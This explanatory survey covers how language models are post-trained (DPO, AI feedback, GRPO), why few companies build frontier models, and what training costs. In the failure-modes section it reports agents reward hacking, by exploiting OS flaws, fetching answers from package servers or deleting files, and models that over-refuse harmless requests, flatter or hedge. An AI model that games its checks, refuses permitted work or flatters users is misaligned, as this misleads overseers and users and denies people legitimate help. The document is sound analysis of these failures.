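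Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their derivation is short. For any reward function, define the distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

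Substituting this expression into the objective for a single prompt gives β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

This alone is of little use, because nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. Replacing π* with the model in training then gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

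L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

At the start, the model equals its frozen copy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 7.4 times as probable and the rejected one one-twentieth as probable. The logarithms are then about 2 and −3, their difference times β is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

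DPO simplifies training considerably because the developer needs only the model, a frozen copy and a file of comparisons, and the model does not have to generate text during training. In the team's tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, DPO did at least as well as PPO, though the largest models had only 6 billion parameters.

In its basic form, DPO trains only on a fixed set of comparisons, and the answers in them often come from an older model. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model keeps producing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them, so training can correct a problem that appears partway through. DPO also leaves the developer without a separate reward model for choosing among samples. And since its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, the preferred answer can become less probable during training as long as the rejected one falls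 proportionally more.

### Feedback from other models

Collecting comparisons from people is slow and expensive, but a language model can make the comparisons instead. The developer gives it a prompt, two answers and a written rubric, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to help someone cause harm", and records its choice. The rest of the procedure is the same, with either a reward model or DPO. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a way to produce preference data for particular qualities, with people contributing only the rubric.

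Meta's tests give some idea of how good AI preference labels were in 2023. Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers from their held-out comparisons. It agreed with Meta's raters on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. Meta's specialised reward models agreed on 63.2% and 64.5%. GPT-4's results are fairly close for a model that wasn't trained on those raters' choices.

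AI feedback makes it much cheaper to repeat the alignment stage, but somebody still has to decide what the rubric should reward. A labelling model can also pass on its biases to every model trained on its labels. It is likely to repeat the same mistake across a large dataset, whereas human raters make different mistakes, which partly average out.

### Rewards from a program

For some tasks the developer can skip preferences and use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward depends on whether an answer matches the known result or code passes its tests. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, removes PPO's value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average reward as the expected score.

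Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and three are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.375. Each correct solution has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, and the update makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable. Some versions also divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and has to replace them as the model improves.

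A run of this kind can be small. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to plan trips using search tools, with groups of eight answers and 1,000 synthetic tasks of mixed difficulty. Sixteen A100 chips were enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model. The reward relied partly on another model, since a DeepSeek model had to convert each written plan into a structured form before the program could check it.

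The KL penalty has become optional. *DeepEyesV2* (2025), which trains a model that works with images and tools, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero. One likely reason is that the penalty keeps the model near answers that a learned reward model can score accurately, while a program that checks arithmetic is just as accurate on unfamiliar answers. The penalty also preserves variety in the model's answers, so without it another part of the training setup has to do that.

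Developers have combined the old and new methods in different ways. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used SFT, then DPO on pairs of answers selected for contrast, then RLVR. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used SFT, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. DeepSeek computed advantages within groups, as in GRPO, and included a penalty for long reasoning in the reward. A setting from 1 to 100 controls that penalty, so users of the finished model can ask for more or less reasoning.

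The same engineers say they introduced no new algorithm and that better tasks and environments account for essentially all of the gains from post-training. By their account, the method is still simple, and the effort has moved to building tasks, each with a problem, a working environment and a way to check the result.

### How long it takes and how much compute it uses

Ettinger and colleagues spent 56 days on Olmo 3 32B, about nine of them on post-training. They later continued the best reinforcement learning run for another three weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

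| Stage | Time and GPUs |
|---|---|
| SFT | 36 hours on 1,024 GPUs (four learning rates in parallel, 256 GPUs each), then about 12 hours of evaluation and merging |
| DPO | About 18 hours for a set of trial runs on 64 GPUs each, spread over several days because the cluster was unstable |
| RLVR | About 5 days, at least one of them lost to stability problems |
| RLVR, continued for Olmo 3.1 | 21 days on 224 GPUs |

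Much of this is repetition. The team says it had to run each stage several times with different settings because the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed than that of pretraining. Reasoning models also write very long answers, so every evaluation takes a lot of compute. The 21-day extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

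In 2022 post-training used a tiny part of the total compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT for the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) They concluded that, for their customers' uses, aligning existing models further was a better investment than training larger ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an even smaller share for post-training, 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours.

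| Model | Post-training's share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.8% | FLOP for the training runs |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | GPU-hours for the training runs |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 16% | Days on the whole cluster, including trials, evaluation and idle chips |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | 22% | The same, plus the GPU-hours of the extension |

The rows are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek-V3's figure excludes the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek distilled into V3. Olmo's figures overstate post-training compute because they count all 1,024 GPUs even when some were idle. But these differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since reinforcement learning for reasoning takes far more computation than a day or two of PPO.

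DeepSeek has since moved in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits more post-training compute and a more robust reinforcement learning method for performance comparable to GPT-5's. By September 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was still improving on coding tasks as DeepSeek added reinforcement learning steps. DeepSeek ran millions of sandboxes (isolated software environments in which the model carries out its tasks) at once. One server holds more than 2,500 sandboxes, so each million needs about 400 servers. The sandboxes run outside the GPU training pool, so GPU-hour counts don't include them.

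In 2023, any team with a base model and a budget for raters could have afforded the computing for post-training. A team that wants a polished chat model can still do this cheaply, especially with DPO and AI feedback. But for a reasoning model near the frontier, post-training now gives better results with more chips, as pretraining does.

### How each stage goes wrong

A reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, and training favours answers that score well on it. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a random error, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer samples 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 3.5 above average but its quality only about 1.8 above, with error making up the difference. Quality still improves in this simple case. But if the reward model makes a few very large errors, the selected answers will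 mostly be ones whose scores are far too high, and more training can make the model worse while its reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

The usual sign that a model is exploiting its reward model is a growing gap between the reward during training and some independent measure. Touvron and colleagues checked for this by scoring their Llama 2-Chat models with a second reward model, trained on public comparisons, and found no divergence. Their comparisons with ChatGPT are less reassuring. Llama 2-Chat's lead was largest when Meta's own reward models scored the answers and smaller when GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still rated Llama 2-Chat's answers better more than 60% of the time. Human raters, on a different set of prompts, preferred Llama 2-Chat in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

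Users also found that Llama 2-Chat refused harmless requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a process (stop a running program), a fault that those scores had not revealed. Lambert noted that Meta's appendix reported refusals of up to 27% on borderline requests, and suspected that the team had trained for too long against reward models that were right only 65–75% of the time. The rule for combining the two reward models may also have contributed, because it would have scored answers below the safety threshold on safety alone, and about one in nine of those answers in Meta's test data was in fact safe. Lambert also thought that the instructions placed before each conversation might be to blame, so over-optimisation is a plausible cause but not an established one.

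Flattery can arise even when the reward model predicts raters perfectly. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one compliments the user's idea and raters choose it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula for π* divides this difference by β before exponentiating, so with β at 0.1 the optimal model multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the two answers were equally likely before, the model now flatters 98% of the time. Developers stop training well before that point, but the calculation shows how training can turn a mild preference among raters into consistent flattery. DPO has the same optimum, so it has the same problem. A developer can test for flattery by asking the model a question with and without the user's opinion and checking whether the answer changes.

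Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar process behind InstructGPT's hedging. When they asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model's answer cited too many unpredictable factors and listed several. The team had instructed raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. Raters probably favoured hedged answers, the reward model learned to score such answers higher, and training then led InstructGPT to hedge even on questions with obvious answers.

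Checking programs remove the rater's biases but have loopholes. DeepSeek's engineers frequently saw agents (models that act through software tools) try to get the reward without doing the task. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the operating system, and others got answers through the servers that supply software packages. Some also deleted essential files and crashed their own environment, apparently by accident. The engineers tightened the limits on what each sandbox could access and counted a crash as a failure. They also have a separate agent inspect each new coding task for loopholes before training begins.

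This kind of cheating is hard to see in the scores, because a successful cheat counts as a correct answer. It can show up in the record of what the agent did, or when a model that passes its training tasks fails on new ones. The checks for coding tasks include tests that fail at the start and should pass at the end, and others that should pass throughout. The second set catches an agent that breaks existing features to make a new test pass. If no one notices a loophole, the agent keeps earning rewards for using it, and there is some concern that habits learned this way spread beyond the training tasks.

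Benchmark problems in the base model's training data can also create false confidence, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score even when the rewards are meaningless, because it only brings out answers the model has already seen. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so outsiders cannot rule this out. The team released a version of Olmo 3 for studies of reinforcement learning, with training problems checked for overlap with the pretraining and midtraining data.

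### What training on preferences can guarantee

If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and the developer has enough comparisons, RLHF and DPO have the same best solution, which has the highest average reward for a given distance from the starting model. This mathematical guarantee applies only to the average over the training prompts. It does not cover kinds of prompts that the developer never included, or consequences that raters could not see in the answer.

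Preference alignment does not rule out any particular answer. The formula for π* multiplies each answer's original probability by a positive number. An answer with a very low reward becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero if the starting model could produce it. A user who tries thousands of phrasings, or finds one that the raters never saw, may still get it.

Despite these limits, preference alignment generalises well beyond the exact comparisons used in training, but nobody can calculate in advance how far. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of tasks that required it to stick to a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. Raters who had not contributed to the training preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

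Whose preferences they are also matters. Ouyang and colleagues describe their 40 contractors as mostly English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia, who were paid to follow OpenAI's written instructions. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison. A single reward score has to average over their disagreements, so a minority that consistently objects to some kind of answer can be overruled every time. The team concluded that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences.

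InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues therefore treated alignment training as one safeguard among several, and suggested monitoring for misuse and limiting how customers may use a model. Those measures work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, as Meta did, but it may then refuse harmless ones too.

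## The views on why developers are few and on who can align their models

Anyone can read how pretraining and preference alignment work, but only a handful of companies have used them to build frontier models. Some people attribute this to the price of compute, others to knowledge that the published accounts leave out. Still others think developers are scarce only at the frontier, because any given level of capability soon becomes cheap enough for many teams to reach. People also disagree about who can study and align these companies' models. In that debate, "alignment" mostly means getting a model to reliably do what people intend.

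### Compute and the capital to buy it

Touvron and colleagues state that compute keeps developers few but don't argue for it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) do, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They argue that scaling laws make the return on compute fairly predictable, so a company that wants the best model has good reason to outspend whoever trained the last one. If all the leading companies reason this way, the cost of competing rises every year even if the method stays simple. They estimated that frontier training runs had become 2.4 times more expensive each year since 2016, and concluded that only a handful of large companies and governments could afford to continue.

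A newcomer faces a higher upfront cost than the cost of a training run suggests. Chips keep most of their value through a few months of training, so Cottier and colleagues count only the lost value toward the cost of the run. But somebody has to pay for the whole cluster before training starts, which the researchers estimate costs ten to a hundred times as much as the run.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with about a tenth of a leader's compute, including many Chinese and open-weight developers, could keep up through clever methods. A shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps the leader. For example, an algorithm that halves everyone's compute needs leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

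By that test, inventing better methods does not help much. A shortage of chips may push a company to try riskier ideas, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with several good ones, including GRPO. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also improve efficiency more in larger runs. And the richest companies can outbid the others for researchers.

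Copying a method takes less time than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, during which the leader would keep advancing. Leaders can also copy others, most easily developers who publish their weights.

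Distillation passes the test best, because a company that already has the strongest model gains much less from it. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. A follower still has to build its own reinforcement learning environments, and a leader can restrict its best models to internal use or selected customers. The essay concludes that compute matters most in deciding who competes at the frontier, though it notes that the evidence is limited and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could change this.

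Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, extend the argument to countries. They think a middle-sized state can control where models run and what data they can access, but that only a few states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They also call human talent essential to AI development, so money for chips would not be enough. *Language Models* also lists data as a constraint, because web text may run short and a company that owns a large platform has text that its rivals lack.

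### Knowledge missing from the published recipe

Yi Tay trained language models at Google before he co-founded Reka, a startup that had to build everything from scratch. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (March 2024), he described what his team learned that they had not found in any paper. Reka rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Some clusters needed only minor repairs, while others with the same type of chip failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty GPUs. On some, saving a checkpoint took so long that it timed out, and on others the whole run slowed down when a colleague moved a large file. Tay found it almost impossible to tell in advance whether a cluster would be reliable.

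At Google, by contrast, he had once trained a 20-billion-parameter model by accidentally leaving the job running for a month, with no failures. He attributes much of the difference to the people who manage the hardware. Reka ended up writing its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installing its own file system.

Experience also took the place of many experiments at Reka. Tay says the systematic way to find a good recipe is to train models at 1, 8, 64 and then 300 billion parameters, carrying the best settings forward each time. Reka could not afford this, so the team changed many settings at once and relied on instincts from earlier jobs. After very few short trials, it had strong models of 7 and 21 billion parameters. Tay claims that Reka matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year. This was impressive work, but somewhat behind the frontier, since GPT-4 had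 been out for a year by then. Tay also complains that scarce compute made everything harder, which gives some support to those who stress compute.

Willison (2024) points out in his link blog that Google provides its researchers with clusters, so even an expert who had worked there had never had to learn how to bargain for them. Weights & Biases' *Current best practices for training LLMs from scratch* claims more broadly that developers often pass on critical details of training by word of mouth. The company sells software for tracking training runs, so it benefits when customers expect pitfalls, but it has also watched many teams try to train models.

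Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, although Meta was not short of chips or staff. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 25 times as much compute as Llama 2's largest run. The gap could therefore be due to missing knowledge, as this view holds, to the smaller training run, or to both.

### A shortage only at the leading edge

In April 2023 a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) names as Luke Sernau, wrote in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

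Sernau's evidence was the burst of activity after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA leaked that March. Within weeks, hobbyists and university groups had trained it to follow instructions and made it run on laptops. Many used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to each large matrix. A 5,120-by-5,120 matrix has 26.2 million entries. LoRA can write its correction as the product of a 5,120-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-5,120 matrix, which together have 81,920 entries, or 320 times fewer. People can also stack one correction on another, so improvements accumulate without a new pretraining run. Sernau estimated that an update cost about $100. He argued that many people making quick improvements to small models would make faster progress than a company that retrains a giant one from scratch.

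He also thought secrecy was useless, because researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors and took what they knew with them. Someone who believes that the important knowledge is unwritten could accept this and still draw the opposite conclusion, because knowledge that leaves with people reaches the few companies that can hire them.

Most of Sernau's examples shared the weakness of starting from LLaMA, whose pretraining Meta had paid for, though he also cited one family of models that the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch. He also relied on a comparison in which GPT-4 scored a small open model against commercial chatbots, a method he himself called suspect. He predicted that open models would eventually surpass OpenAI's, but more than three years later closed models still lead.

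Makers of open models make a more modest version of the argument. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that once Meta released its weights, other companies would not have to pay to repeat the same pretraining. They also found that an ordinary commercial network connected up to 2,000 GPUs almost as well as an expensive specialised one, and expected this to open pretraining to more teams. But Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, which makes the open GLM models, as suggesting that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

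In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur consider frontier models largely interchangeable and the cost of switching between them low, so they apply the Bertrand paradox from economics. Suppose two companies offer equally good models that each cost $1 to run per million tokens. If one charges $3, the other can take its customers by charging $2.90, and the undercutting continues until both charge about $1. Neither then earns anything towards the cost of training. Narayanan and Kapur found a similar pattern in railways, telecoms and aviation, where the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept the profits. They expect AI developers to escape this price competition by selling applications and embedding themselves in their customers' businesses.

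This supports the idea that a lead in models does not last, but it gives much less reason to expect more developers. Two sellers are enough for a price war, and a newcomer who foresees one has little reason to spend a billion dollars to enter the market. Some of the railway companies in that history went bankrupt, which left fewer competitors.

### Alignment research inside the frontier developers

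Anthropic gives the need to study frontier models as a major reason it exists. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) concedes that safety researchers might in principle learn what they need from small models, but says that this is not the case. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones and that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, which could understand their own situation well enough to deceive people, and researchers cannot observe that failure in a weaker model.

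Some proposed remedies also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and in debate, models argue against each other before a judge. If a small model criticises badly, a researcher learns little about the method from its failure. Anthropic adds that researchers must measure how safety methods change with scale, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models will provide convincing evidence.

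The company admits that this reasoning puts it in an awkward position, because it has to build frontier models to study them, and building them may speed up the race it worries about. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also wants safety researchers close to the product, so that their findings reach real systems quickly. The argument is convenient for a company that sells frontier models, so its factual premises need independent checking.

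OpenAI takes a similar position. Its February 2026 *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* described frontier developers as uniquely placed to do work that depends on their models and on a great deal of compute, but conceded that they have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards frontier models as the best material for study. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes at length, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued for slowing down to make use of them.

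### Alignment research on open models

Touvron and colleagues hoped their detailed account of Llama 2-Chat would let other researchers reproduce tuned models and make them safer. Sernau thought this was already happening. In the leaked text that Patel and Ahmad published, he credited Open Assistant, a volunteer project that released public preference data, with making RLHF cheap for small experimenters.

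The general argument is that researchers need access to a model's weights. With the weights, they can retrain the model, examine its internals and let a rival team repeat the experiment years later, even if the company that made the model has lost interest in it. Direct preference optimization is an example of what such research can lead to. Rafailov and colleagues tested it only on small models, and the Allen Institute for AI later used it to train Olmo 3.

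Some alignment research doesn't need a large model. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund the institute created. OpenAI, which contributed $7.5 million, lists complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the subjects the fund covers. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, far less than a frontier training run costs. OpenAI also argues that outsiders' independence matters because today's dominant methods may fail to scale, and teams with no stake in a company's plans are more likely to have tried something else.

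None of this shows that outsiders can do most alignment research on open models. DPO aligns a model with stated preferences, but it may do nothing about deception. Anthropic's objection is also hard to answer with experiments on small models, because they would miss any failure that appears only in more capable systems. A defender of outside research can reply that open-weight models keep improving too, and that the best are now more capable than the frontier models of 2023. That reply depends on companies continuing to publish weights. Meta has stopped doing so for its strongest models, and in April 2026 Epoch AI noted signs that Alibaba was moving in the same direction.

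### Guaranteed access to closed models

Outsiders who need a frontier model can already ask developers for access. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a programme that has given selected researchers access to Claude since 2022. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, running from September to the following February. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), fellows receive stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Each company chooses the researchers and sets the terms, so its critics have no guarantee of access.

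Access can also end without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, which would have immediately stopped any outside study that relied on them.

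Advocates of guaranteed access argue that nobody can judge a system's alignment from its answers alone, or from its maker's account of how it was trained. Amodei now makes much of this case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he described political institutions as too slow to respond to AI. The Decoder reported that he called for mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including loss of control over AI systems, and for a government agency with the power to block a dangerous model.

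His September essay went further, proposing that each frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. The Indian Express quotes him as saying the team would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. The team would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of training pipelines as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

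TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, an Italian report, says that Anthropic's outside evaluators have limited access to the company's offices and tools but can publish without editorial control. A CNBC report of October 2026, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, says the companies had not settled who pays the evaluators, how much they may see or to whom they report. It also says that OpenAI had just dismissed three employees. Two of them believed that they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

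Embedded evaluators would also meet only part of the demand, because their job is to verify and report. A researcher who wants to know why a model conceals its actions may need to train altered versions of it, and no company has promised outsiders the right to do that.

### Which views fit together

Several of these positions are compatible because they concern different things. Compute can determine who trains this year's best model while last year's capabilities become cheap for everyone. Experience can also matter even if compute is important. Developers spend money on both chips and staff, and Cottier and colleagues found that staff made up a substantial part of development costs for the models they examined. The positions conflict when someone claims that good people can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, which Epoch AI doubts, or that enough chips can make up for inexperienced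 people, which Tay's account makes hard to believe.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, separates two questions that people often treat as one: how much capital a competitive model requires, and how interchangeable the models are. His four scenarios are the possible combinations of answers.

| | Low capital barrier | High capital barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | "Generic AI": more companies catch up with the frontier | "Brent Crude AI": a few very large companies sell nearly the same product |
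| Distinct models | "Specialized Frontiers": different companies lead in different fields | "Big AI": the largest technology companies keep the frontier to themselves |

Narayanan and Kapur's price war could happen in either box of the top row. Sernau's prediction could come true only in the top-left box. Someone who thinks compute is decisive expects the situation to stay in the right-hand column, but may have no opinion about the row.

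OpenAI combines two positions on alignment by dividing the work between companies, which run experiments on frontier models, and outside researchers, who work on theory. Anthropic's early argument leads naturally to the demand for access, because if only frontier models show the worst failures, independent researchers need those models too. The main disagreement is between those who want to open closed models to researchers and those who think open models are good enough, since a government or foundation with a limited budget has to choose which to support.

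The two disputes are also connected. If followers catch up within months, a researcher with an open model is studying something close to the recent frontier, which makes Anthropic's objection much weaker. A growing gap would strengthen the case for guaranteed access.

### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that evidence could settle, at least in part.

- What does a frontier developer's money buy? A budget that goes mostly on chips would favour the explanation from compute. Large sums for staff and data would give the other ingredients more weight, though a poor company could not afford those either.
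- How much of the recipe is unwritten? The informative cases are teams that had enough chips and worked from published accounts, especially teams that failed until they hired someone with experience.
- How fast do followers catch up, and does the delay shrink? A steady delay of a few months would fit both a permanent shortage at the frontier and a rapid spread of everything behind it.
- What does each form of access permit? Evaluators may be able to confirm that a company keeps its promises and still be unable to run the experiments that alignment research requires.
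- Do findings carry over from small or open models to frontier ones? If the same failures appear in both and the same remedies work, outsiders can do a great deal without anyone's permission.
- Is a world with fewer developers safer? Cottier and colleagues suggest that a few companies could coordinate more easily, but worry about weak public oversight of a powerful technology. The effect of one more careful developer is also in dispute. Amodei argues that Anthropic's example pushes its competitors towards better practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also pushes them to race.

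## What a frontier developer spends its money on

If the cost of compute is why there are few frontier developers, compute should be a large share of their spending. Outsiders long had to estimate those budgets from limited information, but three developers have now published accounts in order to sell shares. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic published its prospectus that October. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. But final training runs seem to use only a small part of what developers spend on research computing, so the price of one run is a poor guide to how much money a newcomer would need.

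### How Cottier and colleagues counted the cost

Cottier and colleagues worked before any of these accounts existed, with data on models published up to the end of 2023. They estimated the cost of a final training run in two ways. One was to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip. The other, which they preferred, was to calculate how much value the chips lose during the run:

cost ≈ V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

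V is the starting value of one chip, including its share of the server and network. H is the number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor of 0.32 comes from how quickly newer chips improve in performance per dollar. If a chip worth $30,000 runs for 90 days, the formula gives a cost of about $2,400, or $1.10 an hour, and the researchers then add electricity. Renting usually costs more because the chip's owner has other expenses and wants a profit. The researchers' rental estimates were about twice as high on average.

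By the preferred method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Training costs grew 2.4-fold a year by this method and 2.5-fold when calculated from rental prices, so the choice of method hardly affects the growth rate.

The team also estimated the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). They multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4 to allow for experiments and failed attempts. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named on each paper and assumed typical pay of $330,000 a year. For three of the models, they assumed a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the project.

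| Expense | Share of development cost | Share if staff equity is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

By these figures, staff cost nearly as much as chips for some models. The staff cost estimates are rough, though, and depend heavily on how one values shares in a young company.

The team forecasts a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 by extrapolating from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the figure would be $1.1 billion. At the ends of their 90% range for the growth rate, 2.0 and 2.9, it would be about $560 million or $2.3 billion.

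Frontier developers do not publish what their training runs cost, so the forecast of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 can be checked only against other estimates. At $2 per chip-hour, the estimated compute for Grok 4 would cost about $930 million. The preferred method would give about half that, or $460 million. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the trend implied a cost of about $300 million. Costs therefore seem to have kept up with the trend or exceeded it, and the billion-dollar run is likely but unconfirmed.

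Cottier and colleagues cite Amodei's prediction that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024. OpenAI probably did not spend that much on any run that year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that all the final runs in its 2024 research budget cost about $500 million combined.

### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

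In December 2024 DeepSeek gave a cost figure for DeepSeek-V3 that made these sums look far too high. Its engineers had multiplied the hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Long-context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
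| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The arithmetic is correct, and the figure measures the same kind of cost as the $2.75 million for Olmo 3 32B. DeepSeek's engineers warned in the same report that it covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and it uses a rental price for the 2,048 chips instead of the cost of owning the cluster.

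Few people paid attention to the number until January 2025, when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 became famous. Many commentators then wrongly quoted it as the cost of R1, or of catching up with OpenAI, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. The number excludes the further training that R1 needed on top of V3, and the billions pay for research, data centres and serving customers as well as for final runs.

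The closest comparison for DeepSeek-V3's training run is GPT-4's final run, which would have cost perhaps $80 million at rental prices, about 14 times as much. That is a large saving in the 21 months between the two models, and much of it must come from better methods and chips. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 900 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but that total covers a year of research rather than one run.

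### Final runs as a share of research compute

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, tried to measure the costs that DeepSeek left out. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose in their listing documents how much they spent on computing for research and development. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the compute used in the final training runs and compare it with the total spending on R&D compute. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

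| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

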